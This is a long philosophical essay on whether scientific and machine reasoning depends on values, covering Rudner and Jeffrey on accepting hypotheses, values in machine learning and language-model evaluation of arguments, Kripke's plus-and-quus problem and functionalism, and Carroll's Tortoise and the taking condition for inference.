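Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, made this reply with the example of a polio vaccine. The hypothesis that a batch contains no active virus is the same whether a doctor wants to give the vaccine to children or a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.95, and the doctor needs 0.999 but the vet needs only 0.9, then the vet should use the vaccine and the doctor shouldn't. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis misleads the doctor, and one who rejects it misleads the vet. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because it deprives the monkeys of a vaccine that is good enough for them. Jeffrey concluded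 that the scientist should report 0.95 and leave the decision to each of them. The difficulty is worse for scientific laws, because nobody could list all their uses in advance.

Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that to determine that the probability is 0.95 is to accept the hypothesis that it is 0.95, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that it is not the scientist's business to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. That seems right about belief, since someone can be 95 per cent confident that a batch is clean without accepting a further claim about how confident she ought to be. It is less convincing about publication, because a scientist who publishes "0.95" is asking people to rely on it, and she has to decide whether she has checked her calculations enough.

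Jeffrey admitted other difficulties with his view. Textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws without attaching probabilities to them, and nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities in general. He thought these difficulties might refute his own view but could not vindicate Rudner's.

Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument fails, but argues that scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgements in practice. For example, a minister may ask whether a flood is "likely" or "very likely" when the hydrologist's confidence is near the border between the two. The word she picks could determine whether anyone builds a wall. She can choose it by considering the harm a flood would do or the expense of an unnecessary wall, or she can follow a fixed convention,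 which someone also had to choose.

### Purely epistemic values

Levi, unlike Jeffrey, thought scientists do accept hypotheses. He distinguished what to believe from how to act, so on his view a toxicologist could believe a batch is safe and still refuse to sell it. Heather Douglas and Torsten Wilholt have defended Rudner's conclusion more recently, but Henschen thinks they have refuted neither Levi nor Jeffrey.

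Levi thought that belief involves epistemic values, which concern only truth and information. An inquirer wants to avoid error, but she also wants informative answers. If she suspended judgement about everything, she would never be wrong, but she would never learn anything. Suppose a historian has some evidence that a canal opened in 1792, and nothing practical depends on the date. She could believe it at a probability of 0.7 or wait for 0.95. Her choice depends on how much she minds being wrong compared with not knowing.

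Levi's distinction also helps with the choice of a logic. At the end of his paper, Rudner discussed Rudolf Carnap's view that choosing a language for science is a practical decision and not a discovery. W. V. Quine replied that if this is true of language and logic, it is equally true of every scientific hypothesis. Rudner considered such practical decisions value judgements and counted Quine as an ally. But a decision can be practical without depending on ethics. Someone might prefer one logic because it makes proofs shorter, without having any opinion about what the proofs are for.

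Whether reasoning depends on values varies with the kind of reasoning and the kind of value. Deriving a conclusion within a chosen logic doesn't require a value judgement. Choosing the logic or deciding what to believe on incomplete evidence may require ranking epistemic goals. Deciding what to do requires moral and practical values. Belief and action are easiest to separate for a historian working alone. They are harder to separate for an adviser, whose words are also acts, and for a computer program that turns estimates directly into decisions.

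### Why learning needs assumptions

A machine-learning program can't draw general conclusions from examples alone. Suppose a program has to sort eight emails into spam and ordinary mail, and it has the correct labels for seven. The eighth could still be either. If we count the two possibilities equally, any program's prediction for the eighth email is right half the time on average, whether the program looks for similar messages, copies the most common label or picks at random. The same is true of each further email without a label. This is the idea behind the no-free-lunch theorems, which the computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. They show that no learning algorithm is more accurate than any other when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the unseen cases.

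Spam filters nevertheless work, because their designers don't treat all these possibilities as equal. They assume, for example, that emails with similar wording tend to belong in the same category. Such assumptions are indispensable, but they are claims about the world that can be true or false. The theorems therefore don't show that a learning algorithm depends on values. We need another reason to think that values determine which assumptions to make.

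In *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, Johnson asks whether even a superhuman engineer with no interest in money or status could produce a value-free algorithm for real decisions. Data always fit more than one conclusion, so the engineer has to rely on what Johnson calls "canons of inductive inference". The philosopher Thomas Kuhn gave a well-known list of candidates: accuracy, consistency, breadth of scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Defenders of value-free science accept these as epistemic values but exclude moral and political ones. Johnson uses arguments from feminist philosophy of science to deny that anyone can separate the two kinds of value.

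One of Johnson's arguments concerns the reasons for choosing a canon. Kuhn's list includes consistency with accepted theories in other fields. The philosopher Helen Longino pointed out that if accepted theories ignore women, a preference for agreeing with them makes new theories more likely to ignore women too, and people content with how things are will find the preference natural. Johnson also gives the example of a sleeping drug that regulators approved after trials that ignored differences between men's and women's metabolisms, which led women to take doses that were too high. Treating the male body as standard was simpler, but this simplicity reflected whose bodies people thought mattered.

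The drug example is less decisive than it looks. The assumption that women process the drug as men do was false, and a scientist who cared only about accuracy would have had reason to test it. In *Values in Machine Learning*, Sterkenburg distinguishes reasons that motivate a choice from reasons that justify it. A politician who owns nursing homes might vote for better care for the elderly to make money, although there is also a good case for the policy. Likewise, sexism might explain why researchers assumed that metabolism was the same in women and men, but whether the assumption was justified is a question about metabolism.

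Sterkenburg thinks that some arguments go too quickly from the need for assumptions to the presence of values, because there are epistemic reasons for preferring one algorithm to another. But he agrees with Johnson that building a working system inevitably also involves moral or practical judgements, which he attributes to the engineers and not to the algorithm.

Johnson's other main argument comes from Rudner, and it is stronger for machines than for historians. We would accept more mistakes from a program that recognises people in order to switch on an office light than from one that does so to stop a car from hitting them. Her main example is software that estimates the probability that a defendant will commit another crime. If the estimate is 0.3, the defendant goes to jail under a rule that detains anyone above 0.1, but goes home under a rule that detains only those above 0.9. Choosing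 between these rules depends on how bad we think it is to jail someone who would have done nothing wrong. A designer could follow Jeffrey and have the program report only the probability. Johnson considers a similar proposal to restrict the ideal of value-free reasoning to updating probabilities on fixed evidence. She replies that values might enter even there, through the choice of canons, and that such programs would have very limited uses.

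### Designers' values and a system's values

Even measuring accuracy involves choices. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, discusses a common score called the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of a program's positive results that are correct) with recall (the share of real positives that it finds). Its formula is

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall),

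where a larger β gives more weight to recall. Imagine two programs that look for tumours. One has a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, and the other has these figures reversed. With β = 1, both score 0.64. With β = 2, the cautious program scores 0.55 and the one that finds more tumours scores 0.78. With β = 0.5, the scores swap. "Which program is more accurate?" has no answer until someone decides how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to raise a false alarm.

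Ratti is mainly interested in "epistemic control", the extent to which scientists can check a system against the standards of their field and understand how it reaches its results. He thinks that they keep more control than pessimists fear, because people choose the data, the measures and the trade-offs even when nobody can interpret the finished model. But using the system also changes what scientists do. Models in cancer genomics are good at classifying tumours but bad at revealing mechanisms, so biologists who rely on them come under pressure to value prediction over explanation. Ratti says that the system brings norms with it, meaning that people have to work in certain ways to use it successfully. He stops short of saying that the model itself contains the preference for prediction, since that claim is notoriously hard to defend.

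Language models complicate the question because they produce statements about how one should reason. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes conversations in which Claude Sonnet 4 rated political arguments attributed to different politicians and organisations. The model wrote in one conversation that the strength of an argument has nothing to do with who makes it, and in another that considering the source was important. Neither answer specified when its principle should apply.

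Loi also reports a preregistered experiment with 2,976 ratings from six systems. In one comparison, GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about AI policy and national security 0.36 out of 1 on average when it was attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when the same text was attributed to the College Republicans. For an argument about civil rights, the averages were 0.74 and 0.72. The effect of the source therefore depended on what the argument said, since a fixed preference for Republicans would have raised both ratings by the same amount. Loi suggests that the model marked down arguments that didn't fit their supposed authors, although the experiment can't isolate this cause. GPT-4o showed only small effects in every comparison.

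Loi argues that telling models to ignore sources altogether isn't a neutral policy. When we can check a proof line by line, its author is irrelevant, but we can't check most of what people tell us. If a tobacco executive admits that smoking is dangerous, the fact that the admission is against his interests is evidence that it is true. Loi therefore proposes an "epistemic constitution", a public set of principles for how AI systems should assess claims and express confidence. Some of its eight principles, such as expressing no more confidence than the evidence warrants, need only epistemic values to support them. Another requires systems to represent disagreements fairly, partly because people could reasonably object to having their views distorted. Loi adapts this test from the moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. Choosing this norm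 for reasoning therefore depends on how people ought to treat each other.

Writing such principles down makes the designers' values easier to criticise, but a system that conforms to them needn't hold those values. If an engineer lowers a tumour detector's threshold from 0.9 to 0.1, the detector then behaves as if missed tumours matter more than false alarms, although nothing in the program compares the two harms. Loi also avoids claiming that language models have beliefs.

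A well-placed threshold for evidence is not enough to show that a system itself makes a value judgement. We could ask a language model whether a mushroom is edible, first for a field guide's index and then for a child's lunch, and see whether it requires more evidence the second time. If it did so uninstructed, it would be adjusting to what is at stake. But its training data contain many examples of people being cautious about mushrooms, and it might be reproducing their caution without weighing anything.

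## What separates following a rule from merely conforming to it?

Following a rule means doing what it requires because of the rule. A language model that only reproduced people's caution about mushrooms could conform to a rule of caution without following it. Philosophers have found it hard to explain what it is to act because of a rule, even for people doing simple sums.

Ludwig Wittgenstein raised the problem in his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Suppose a teacher writes "2, 4, 6, 8, 10" and a pupil continues with "12, 14, 16". The pupil is right if the rule is "add 2" but wrong if it is "add 2 until you reach 10, then add 3", and the teacher's numbers fit both rules. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke built an argument from Wittgenstein's remarks. Most later writers discuss that argument, whether or not Wittgenstein would have accepted it.

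### Plus and quus

Suppose Nadia has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has done only finitely many sums, so for each of us there is some number that would serve.) Somebody asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, if she means to use "+" as she always has. He suggests that by "+" she used to mean a different function, "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
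x quus y = 5 otherwise.

All of Nadia's past sums fit both plus and quus. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. Her past answers therefore can't settle which function she meant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that the sceptic is asking whether Nadia's "+" stood for addition when she used it in the past. He accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, and he doesn't doubt her memory. He lets her cite anything she has ever done, said or thought, and he agrees that his suggestion that it didn't stand for addition is wild and no doubt false. But if it is false, some fact must make it false, and he wants to know which one. If no fact settles what she meant then, it is hard to see how any could settle what she means now.

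Nadia could reply that she learned a general rule, not just a list of examples. To add two numbers, she counts out a heap of marbles for each, pushes the heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "count in the usual way, unless one of the heaps had 57 marbles or more, in which case say 5".

Nadia could also try the mathematicians' definition of addition, which says that for every x and y, adding 0 to x gives x, and adding the number after y to x gives the number after x + y. Quaddition breaks this rule, because 1 quus 56 is 57 but 1 quus 57 is 5, and the rule requires 58. So the definition excludes quaddition, provided that "every" covers numbers as large as 56. The sceptic replies that by "every number" Nadia meant every number below 56. Whatever rule she offers for applying her rule, he can ask how she applies that one. This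 leads to a regress, so at some point she has to apply a rule without consulting another. A related regress threatens some accounts of inference.

Mental images don't settle what someone means by a word either. Suppose Nadia remembers the meaning of "green" by imagining a green patch. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date and blue afterwards. Before that date, her patch is as much a sample of grue as of green, so it can't determine which of the two she means. Kripke also considered the view, which some philosophers accept, that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state that we can't explain in other terms. He thought this left it mysterious how one state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums.

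### Dispositions

A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, Nadia may have been disposed to answer 125 if asked for 68 + 57, even if nobody ever asked her. Perhaps she meant addition because she was disposed to give sums as answers. This is the simplest dispositional account, and it relies on the answers she would have given as well as those she gave.

But she has only finitely many such dispositions. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them. The sceptic can therefore redefine quaddition so that it differs from addition only for numbers too large for her to handle, and her dispositions will fit both functions again.

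Suppose Nadia also tends to forget to carry when she adds long columns. If her dispositions determine what she means, she means a function that has her lapses built in, and she computes it perfectly. Counting only the answers she would give after checking doesn't solve the problem, because people sometimes change right answers to wrong ones when they check. Millikan (1990) reports in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that she often does this with long columns of figures.

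Kripke thought that even if a person's dispositions matched the correct sums perfectly, they would not explain what makes her answers correct. A man who sees the meaningless sign "*" between two numbers might say whatever number comes into his head. If everything has a cause, his dispositions determine a particular answer for each pair, just as Nadia's do for "+", but none of his answers is right or wrong.

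The natural response is to idealise and say that Nadia means addition if she would give the sum with unlimited memory and no mistakes, but this has two problems. Nobody knows what she would say with unlimited memory. And forgetting to carry is a mistake only if she was trying to add, so calling it a mistake assumes that she means addition, which the account was supposed to explain.

### Kripke on machines

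Kripke used the same objection against functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by their causal roles rather than by what they are made of. Functionalists often compare the mind to a computer program. A mechanical adding machine carries a one by turning a gear and an electronic machine does it with a pulse, but both can run the same program. Kripke discussed functionalism in his book mostly in a long footnote, and he developed the argument in lectures in 1984. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) works from a transcript of one of those lectures.

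Kripke began with the limits of memory. A finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states, can add numbers of any length by working through the digits from right to left, because it only has to store whether to carry. It can't multiply numbers of any length. To multiply 1,000 by 1,000, for example, it reads three zeros and then a 1 in each number. After the digits run out, it still has to write more zeros before the final 1, and how many depends on how many it has read. If the numbers are long enough, a fixed memory can't store that count. So if brains are like finite automata, no program that runs on a brain gives the right product for every pair of numbers.

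A Turing machine has unlimited storage because its tape is endless. But Kripke pointed out that a Turing machine is an abstract program. Any physical device that runs it has limited storage, sometimes goes wrong and eventually wears out. Let N be a power of ten greater than the number of particles in the visible universe. Burgess defines "nultiplication" as the function that gives the product for numbers less than N and 0 otherwise. No calculator will ever produce an answer that shows whether it multiplies or nultiplies.

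Kripke argues that malfunctioning is not a physical property, which Burgess considers the crucial point. We therefore can't explain why the calculator counts as multiplying just by saying that it would give the product if it didn't malfunction. A machine malfunctions when it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and that depends on the program. Suppose a gear sticks and an adding machine prints 5 for 68 + 57. The machine has broken down if it is supposed to add, but it is working correctly if it is supposed to quadd, in which case a machine whose gear turned smoothly would be faulty. Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the resulting circle. We don't know which function a machine computes until we idealise away its breakdowns, which requires already knowing the function.

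Ordinary computers have the same ambiguity as a machine with stuck gears. A register with eight binary digits can hold the numbers from 0 to 255. If it adds 200 and 100 and drops the final carry, it shows 44, which is 300 − 256. One engineer may call this an overflow error while another, who wanted arithmetic that wraps round like the hours on a clock, calls it the right answer, even if they agree about how every transistor behaves.

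We usually settle which rule a device is following by asking what its designers intended. This doesn't work for a device that fell from the sky, as Kripke put it, or for a brain that nobody designed. Appealing to designers also concedes that facts about the device alone don't settle the question. Buechner (2018), in *Does Kripke’s Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View of What Computers Are?*, thinks that the problem threatens even the usual definition of a computer as a physical machine for performing physical computations. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) defends the more general claim that nothing objectively follows a logical or mathematical rule in virtue of its physical properties alone.

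Functionalists still defend their view. Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, argues that a small, natural addition to the standard account of computing a function avoids the circle. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, defends functionalism against Hilary Putnam's related argument that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton.

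One way to resist Kripke is to examine the machine's internal structure. An adding circuit repeats much the same small circuit for each digit, whereas a quadding circuit would need a part that compares the inputs with 57. If we find no such part, we have a good reason to say that the machine adds, without asking its designer. This argument seems right about quaddition, because a machine's internal structure is better evidence of what it computes than its outputs are, and the sceptic's formula describes only outputs.

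Looking inside the register doesn't settle the argument, since both engineers have already done it. It's also unclear whether a stuck gear is a fault in the mechanism or part of it. Kripke objected to choosing the simplest description, because nobody had worked out the right measure of simplicity and any human measure would need interpreting too. Burgess mentions that followers of the philosopher David Lewis think some functions are more natural than others in themselves, regardless of what people find simple. He finds this not credible. Even if it were true, it might not help the engineers, because addition and clock arithmetic both look like natural functions.

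If functionalists are right that internal organisation is enough, any system whose parts are organised in the right way could follow a rule, whatever it is made of and wherever it came from. If Kripke is right, the system also needs something to settle what counts as a breakdown. On the accounts below, either other people or the system's history settles this.

### Agreement with other people

Under the "sceptical solution" that Kripke proposes on Wittgenstein's behalf, no fact about Nadia determines what she means, but other people are still entitled to say that she means addition if her answers agree with theirs often enough. If she started answering 5, they would stop treating her as someone who can add, and a shopkeeper might stop letting her work the till. On this view, it makes no sense to say that someone considered entirely alone is following a rule.

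This account requires very little of a system's internal workings. A machine could satisfy it by giving answers that agree with the community's, provided the community is willing to rely on those answers and correct them.

Two objections suggest that following a rule takes more than agreeing with others. Pettit, in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-following*, objects that the sceptical solution makes "she is following a rule" a compliment for fitting in. Millikan points out that speaking falsely is different from being out of step with one's neighbours. In jackstraws, a player has to lift one straw without moving the others, and whether she succeeds doesn't depend on what anyone agrees. Similarly, if everyone in a village forgot to carry the same digit in a sum, they would all get the sum wrong.

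Pettit thinks that to follow a rule is to control for conforming to it, consciously and intentionally, while knowing that one may fail. An air conditioner also controls for something, since it brings a room back to the set temperature when hot air comes in, and it can break down. But it doesn't try to do this and has no idea of the temperature as a target. People don't always try consciously either. Pettit compares habitual rule-following to a cowboy who strolls behind his cattle and steps in only when one strays. Similarly, someone who mistakes a pepper for a tomato does so without deliberate effort, but looks more carefully once she bites into it.

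The hard question is how people can aim at something they can't define. Pettit answers it by imagining creatures like us who don't yet follow rules and asking how they might begin. First, they become sensitive to a pattern, as animals do through conditioning. They also act together, which makes them aware of the pattern as something they share. Finally, they teach and learn from each other, so when two of them classify something differently, they can recognise that at least one of them isn't working properly. If they disagree about whether a berry is ripe, for example, they can carry it into better light instead of taking a vote.

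For Pettit, then, disagreement is evidence of error but doesn't constitute it, so the whole village can be wrong. He reports that the philosopher Alexander Miller worried that an earlier version of this story may already presuppose rule-following. The worry seems most serious at the last stage, because a creature that treats disagreement as a sign of error seems to have some idea of getting things right. A machine that only corrected its output when a sensor changed would be like the air conditioner. On Pettit's account, it would also have to identify what it was trying to get right, and try harder when something suggested that it had failed.

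### Behaviour that exists because it fits a pattern

Wilfrid Sellars described something in between the two options the regress seems to leave Nadia, which are consulting an endless series of rules and merely happening to behave as a rule requires. In a 1974 paper quoted in Waggish's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he defined "pattern-governed behaviour" as behaviour that shows a pattern because reinforcement has strengthened the tendency to fit it and extinguished the tendency not to. The behaviour doesn't come from an intention to produce the pattern. For example, a small child says "four" after "two plus two" because her parents encouraged answers that fit the addition table and corrected the others, but she needn't be trying to fit the table herself.

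A child taught addition by its parents does more than conform to the addition table, because the table helps explain what the child says. If a parrot squawks "four" at the right moment by luck, the table plays no part in explaining the squawk. The pattern in bees' dances has an explanation similar to the child's, with natural selection in place of parents.

Sellars also distinguished rules about what ought to be the case from rules about what someone ought to do. A clock ought to strike on the hour, but any duty belongs to the person who looks after it. Likewise, before a child understands any rules, her parents can act on the rule that her answers ought to be sums. She doesn't have to interpret an instruction, so the regress doesn't start. Later she understands the rule herself and can correct other people.

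A machine could easily meet the definition of pattern-governed behaviour, since developers often train machines by strengthening whatever produced good answers. But the definition leaves the sceptic's question open. If all the sums in training involved numbers below 57, the rewarded answers fitted quaddition as well as addition. The trainers' intention to teach addition doesn't settle which pattern the machine learned, because the sceptic can also ask what made it true that they had addition in mind. What training produces in language models is also partly an experimental question.

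### Norms from a history of selection

Millikan tries to say which pattern counts, without relying on anyone's intentions. She begins with the hoverfly. A male hovers in one spot and darts after passing females, along with pebbles and distant birds. He doesn't head straight for his target. He turns away from it and accelerates along a line that will intercept it, as long as it has the size and speed of a female. His turn is given by

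turn = angle of the image on his retina − (1/10 × its angular velocity) ± 180°.

If the image is 60° off centre and moving at 100° per second, this gives 60 − 10 − 180 = −130, or a turn of 130° in the opposite direction.

The fly almost certainly doesn't consult this formula. A mechanism makes him conform to it, and that mechanism exists because conforming helped his ancestors catch females. Millikan therefore says that conforming to the formula is one of the fly's biological purposes. A purpose in this sense is an effect that explains why the mechanism spread. Hearts spread because they pumped blood, not because they made a noise, so pumping is one of their purposes. If the wind blows a fly round to the correct angle, his movement coincides with the rule, but he exercises no competence.

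Suppose that no male in history ever caught a female whose image moved at between 500° and 510° per second. The "quoverfly" rule is the same as the hoverfly rule, except that it tells the fly to do nothing in that range, so it too fits every successful chase. Millikan even imagines that all normal hoverflies have a blind spot for those speeds, so that the quoverfly rule fits their dispositions as well. She still denies that it is their rule. Ancestral males caught females because they turned as the hoverfly rule requires, and doing nothing at the blind-spot speeds never helped any of them. So a whole species can fail to conform to its own rule, which would be impossible if dispositions determined the rule.

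In *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012), Feser, himself a critic of materialism, reports Buechner's reply that for any program natural selection might have given us, there is another with equal survival value. Millikan could answer that equal survival value isn't enough. Her coat keeps her warm because it is lined with fur. The coat is also red, but its colour doesn't help explain the warmth, and the extra clause in the quoverfly rule is irrelevant in the same way. She admits that this assumes a real difference between natural properties and artificial ones like grue. Her solution therefore depends on an idea close to the one Burgess finds incredible, but hers is easier to accept because scientists rely on it whenever they leave irrelevant details out of an explanation.

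Nobody inherits a rule for "+", so Millikan also has to explain learned rules. If a rat falls ill after eating, it avoids whatever tasted like that meal. A rat that falls ill after eating soap acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of soap, even if no rat has ever eaten soap before. The new purpose follows from an old general rule and this rat's experience. Millikan thinks that people come to mean addition in a similar way, when very general mechanisms for forming concepts are applied to their schooling. She leaves the details to psychologists. This is a serious gap, because the details would have to show that schooling with small numbers produces a purpose that covers enormous ones.

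On Millikan's account, a system can follow a rule only if it has the right history, whatever it does now. If lightning assembled an exact copy of Nadia, the copy would answer 125 without following any rule. This is hard to believe, although some kind of history does explain how a system's behaviour can be mistaken when nobody is there to judge it. A machine might have a suitable history if training kept some of its settings because they produced sums. It would then have a standard to meet, even for sums it always got wrong. But Millikan's examples are organisms whose ancestors survived and reproduced, and it is debatable whether adjusting numbers in a single machine is similar enough.

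### Is a correctness condition already a value?

Kripke thought an answer to the sceptic had to identify the fact that made Nadia mean addition and show why she was justified in answering 125. He summed up the second requirement by saying that the relation of meaning to future action is "normative, not descriptive".

Almost everyone agrees that words have correctness conditions. As Paul Boghossian noted in 1989, if "green" means green, it follows immediately that the word applies correctly to green things and not to others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), many philosophers take Kripke to be making the stronger claim that meaning creates obligations that hold whatever the speaker wants. On this reading, if Nadia means addition by "+", she ought to answer "68 + 57" with 125 because of what the sign means.

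Anandi Hattiangadi, Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss reject this further claim. They accept that a word's meaning makes some uses correct and others incorrect, but deny that this prescribes anything. Similarly, a fairground height limit divides children into those who are tall enough for a ride and those who aren't, without implying that the shorter ones ought to be taller. By 2005, Boghossian himself was criticizing the normative view.

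Lies are a good test of whether we have an obligation to use words correctly. A car dealer who tells a customer that a rusty van is "sound" has applied the word incorrectly. He ought not to have said it, but the obvious reason is that he cheated the customer, and the meaning of "sound" doesn't seem to add another. His lie also works only if the word keeps its meaning. Daniel Whiting, who defends the normative view, holds that the obligation to use words correctly is real but that other considerations can defeat it. This allows for a kind lie to a frightened child. It is less convincing when someone steps out into a storm and says "lovely weather" ironically, because she needs no excuse and it is hard to find even a defeated obligation that she has broken.

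Claudine Verheggen takes a position in between. She thinks that meaning has only hypothetical implications for what people should do, such as "if you want to say something true, call only green things green", so whether they should use a word correctly depends on what they want. But she also thinks that these implications are essential to meaning. Natural facts can have hypothetical implications too, but not essentially. For example, the fact that it is raining is a reason to take an umbrella if you want to stay dry, but giving people such reasons is not part of what rain is.

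Even if Hattiangadi is right, norms might still help to create meaning. Glüer and Wikforss distinguish norms that follow from a word's meaning from norms that give the word its meaning. The argument about lies concerns only the first kind. On Sellars's account, "plus" means what it does partly because adults think children's answers ought to be sums, and correct them when they aren't. But an anthropologist could describe this practice without judging that anyone ought to answer 125, so an account of meaning can mention people's norms without requiring a value judgement.

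Millikan's standards are even further from values. She calls truth a normative notion because speakers who aim at it can fail, but the purposes she describes needn't be good for anyone. On her account, a rat that eats corn and then falls ill from an unrelated infection acquires the purpose of avoiding the taste of corn. If there is nothing else to eat, the rat will starve because it fulfils that purpose.

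Some philosophers read Kripke's second requirement as a demand for guidance rather than obligation. In Martin Kusch's version, what Nadia means should guide her to the answer 125, and she should be able to cite it to justify her answer. A correctness condition alone can't meet this demand, which concerns how she reaches the answer, because the answers in a stored table can be correct too. But guidance needn't create an obligation. Nadia can be guided by the rule for addition without accepting that she ought to give the sum, just as an intuitionist can apply a classical rule in an exam while rejecting it.

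## Must a reasoner take its premises to support its conclusion?

Inferring might seem to require more than applying a rule for addition. Someone who infers also comes to believe the conclusion, and many philosophers think she must regard her premises as supporting it. If they are right, a machine that never regarded anything as supporting anything else wouldn't infer, however reliable its output. But it is hard to say what regarding the premises this way would contribute to the inference. Lewis Carroll published the classic illustration of this difficulty in 1895.

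### The Tortoise and Achilles

In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the two characters discuss an argument about a triangle:

- A: Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z, and challenges Achilles to use logic to force it to accept Z. It points out that it hasn't yet accepted C, the claim that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, which it does, and he writes C in his notebook as a further premise. He thinks the Tortoise must now accept Z, but it replies that it must do so only if it also accepts D, the claim that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. It grants D willingly, but then Achilles has to write down E, the claim that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.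 Each new premise requires another, so the Tortoise never reaches Z.

Achilles didn't need any of these extra premises, since A and B imply Z without them. The Tortoise's problem is that it never infers Z from them. The usual lesson is that a reasoner has to use a rule of inference, not just believe it. A program that stores the sentences "P" and "if P then Q" but has no instructions for using them will never print "Q", even if it also stores a sentence that states modus ponens. It needs an instruction to print "Q" when it finds "P" and "if P then Q". The philosopher Peter Winch made a similar point about people in 1958, when he wrote that learning to infer is learning to do something.

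In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued more generally against the view that people act intelligently only if they first consider a rule and then apply it. Considering a rule is itself something people can do intelligently or stupidly. A cook whose sauce has curdled might remember a dozen rules about sauces and stupidly pick one about thickening. If she could consider rules intelligently only by first considering a rule about how to consider them, she would need a further rule for that one, and so on without end, so she could never start fixing the sauce. Ryle concluded that skill is not the application of stated rules. People can still consult rules, as beginners often do, but they cannot do so before every intelligent act.

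### The taking condition

The Tortoise has all the right beliefs but doesn't infer. Someone can also move from one belief to another without inferring. In *What is inference?*, Boghossian (2012) borrows an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her startles him into dropping his coffee, which stains his shirt. He then believes that his shirt is stained. His belief about Aline caused his belief about the shirt, but he didn't infer one from the other.

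This causal chain is roundabout, but a direct one can also fall short of inference. Boghossian imagines a depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun" and immediately thinks that there is so much suffering in the world. Such an association isn't inference even when the second thought happens to follow logically from the first. Suppose a boy believes whatever he recites, and he knows a rhyme whose third line follows logically from the first two. If he moves to the third line because of the rhythm, he conforms to a rule of inference but isn't inferring, since he would have come to believe an unrelated third line in the same way.

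Boghossian thinks that these people lack something Frege identified. To infer, a person has to take her premises to support her conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. Boghossian calls this the taking condition. He means it to cover the conscious reasoning that people do themselves, including quick and easy reasoning, but not automatic processing such as the visual system's.

His main argument is that reasoning is something people do with the aim of working out what their beliefs support. He also thinks the condition explains two other facts. A mathematician should be upset to learn that an inference isn't deductively valid, but a scientist needn't be, presumably because they take their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. And ordinary people can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater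 than 2, directly from the axioms of arithmetic, because they can't see that the axioms support it without a proof.

### Taking as a belief

The obvious account of taking, that it is a kind of belief, leads to a regress if that belief is another premise. Suppose that on another morning Maya does infer that the street is wet, from "it rained" and "if it rained, the street is wet". She might also believe that if both premises are true, then the street is wet. This belief has the same form as Carroll's C. If it is another premise, the taking condition applies again, and she needs a further belief about all three premises, and so on.

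We could say instead that the belief stays in the background and isn't a premise. The difference seems to be that Maya bases her conclusion on her premises and not on her background beliefs. But Boghossian points out that this relies on the notion of basing a conclusion on premises, which an account of inference is supposed to explain.

Another problem is that small children reason. In Boghossian's example, Luke is looking for Drew in a game of hide-and-seek and sees Drew's bicycle leaning against a tree. He concludes that Drew isn't behind that tree, because Drew wouldn't have left his bicycle there. Luke may not know what a premise is or what it means for one belief to justify another.

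In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) add that the inference would presumably be rational only if the belief were rational too. Suppose a detective finds the butler's fingerprints on a weapon and believes that they support the conclusion that he did it. She seems to have inferred that belief from a general principle about fingerprints and weapons, so she would have needed a further belief about how the principle supports it. Treating taking as an intuition, in which something merely seems true, helps a little, since people arguably don't have to justify how things seem to them. But it doesn't explain how the intuition leads the detective to the conclusion, unless she reasons from it.

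### Taking as following a rule

Boghossian finds it more promising to treat inference as following a rule. Suppose someone has a rule of answering any email that needs an answer as soon as it arrives. When she follows it, she treats the arrival of such an email as a reason to answer. Similarly, someone who follows modus ponens would treat the premises as a reason for the conclusion, so taking the premises to support the conclusion wouldn't have to be a separate belief. This would also explain why people can use modus ponens on subjects they know almost nothing about. If we tell Maya that a Malament–Hogarth spacetime has no Cauchy surface, and that x is a Malament–Hogarth spacetime, she can conclude that x has no Cauchy surface without knowing what either is.

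Following the email rule seems to involve inference. The person knows what the rule requires, notices that an email has arrived and concludes that she has to answer it. If all inference involves following rules and all rule-following involves inference, nobody can start doing either. This differs from the problem about plus and quus, because Boghossian is willing to grant that there is a fact about which rule she has accepted, and asks how the rule guides her. He doubts that treating the process as unconscious helps, since an unconscious mechanism would also have to work out what the rule requires. According to McHugh and Way, he concluded that inference is primitive, meaning that we can't analyse it in other terms.

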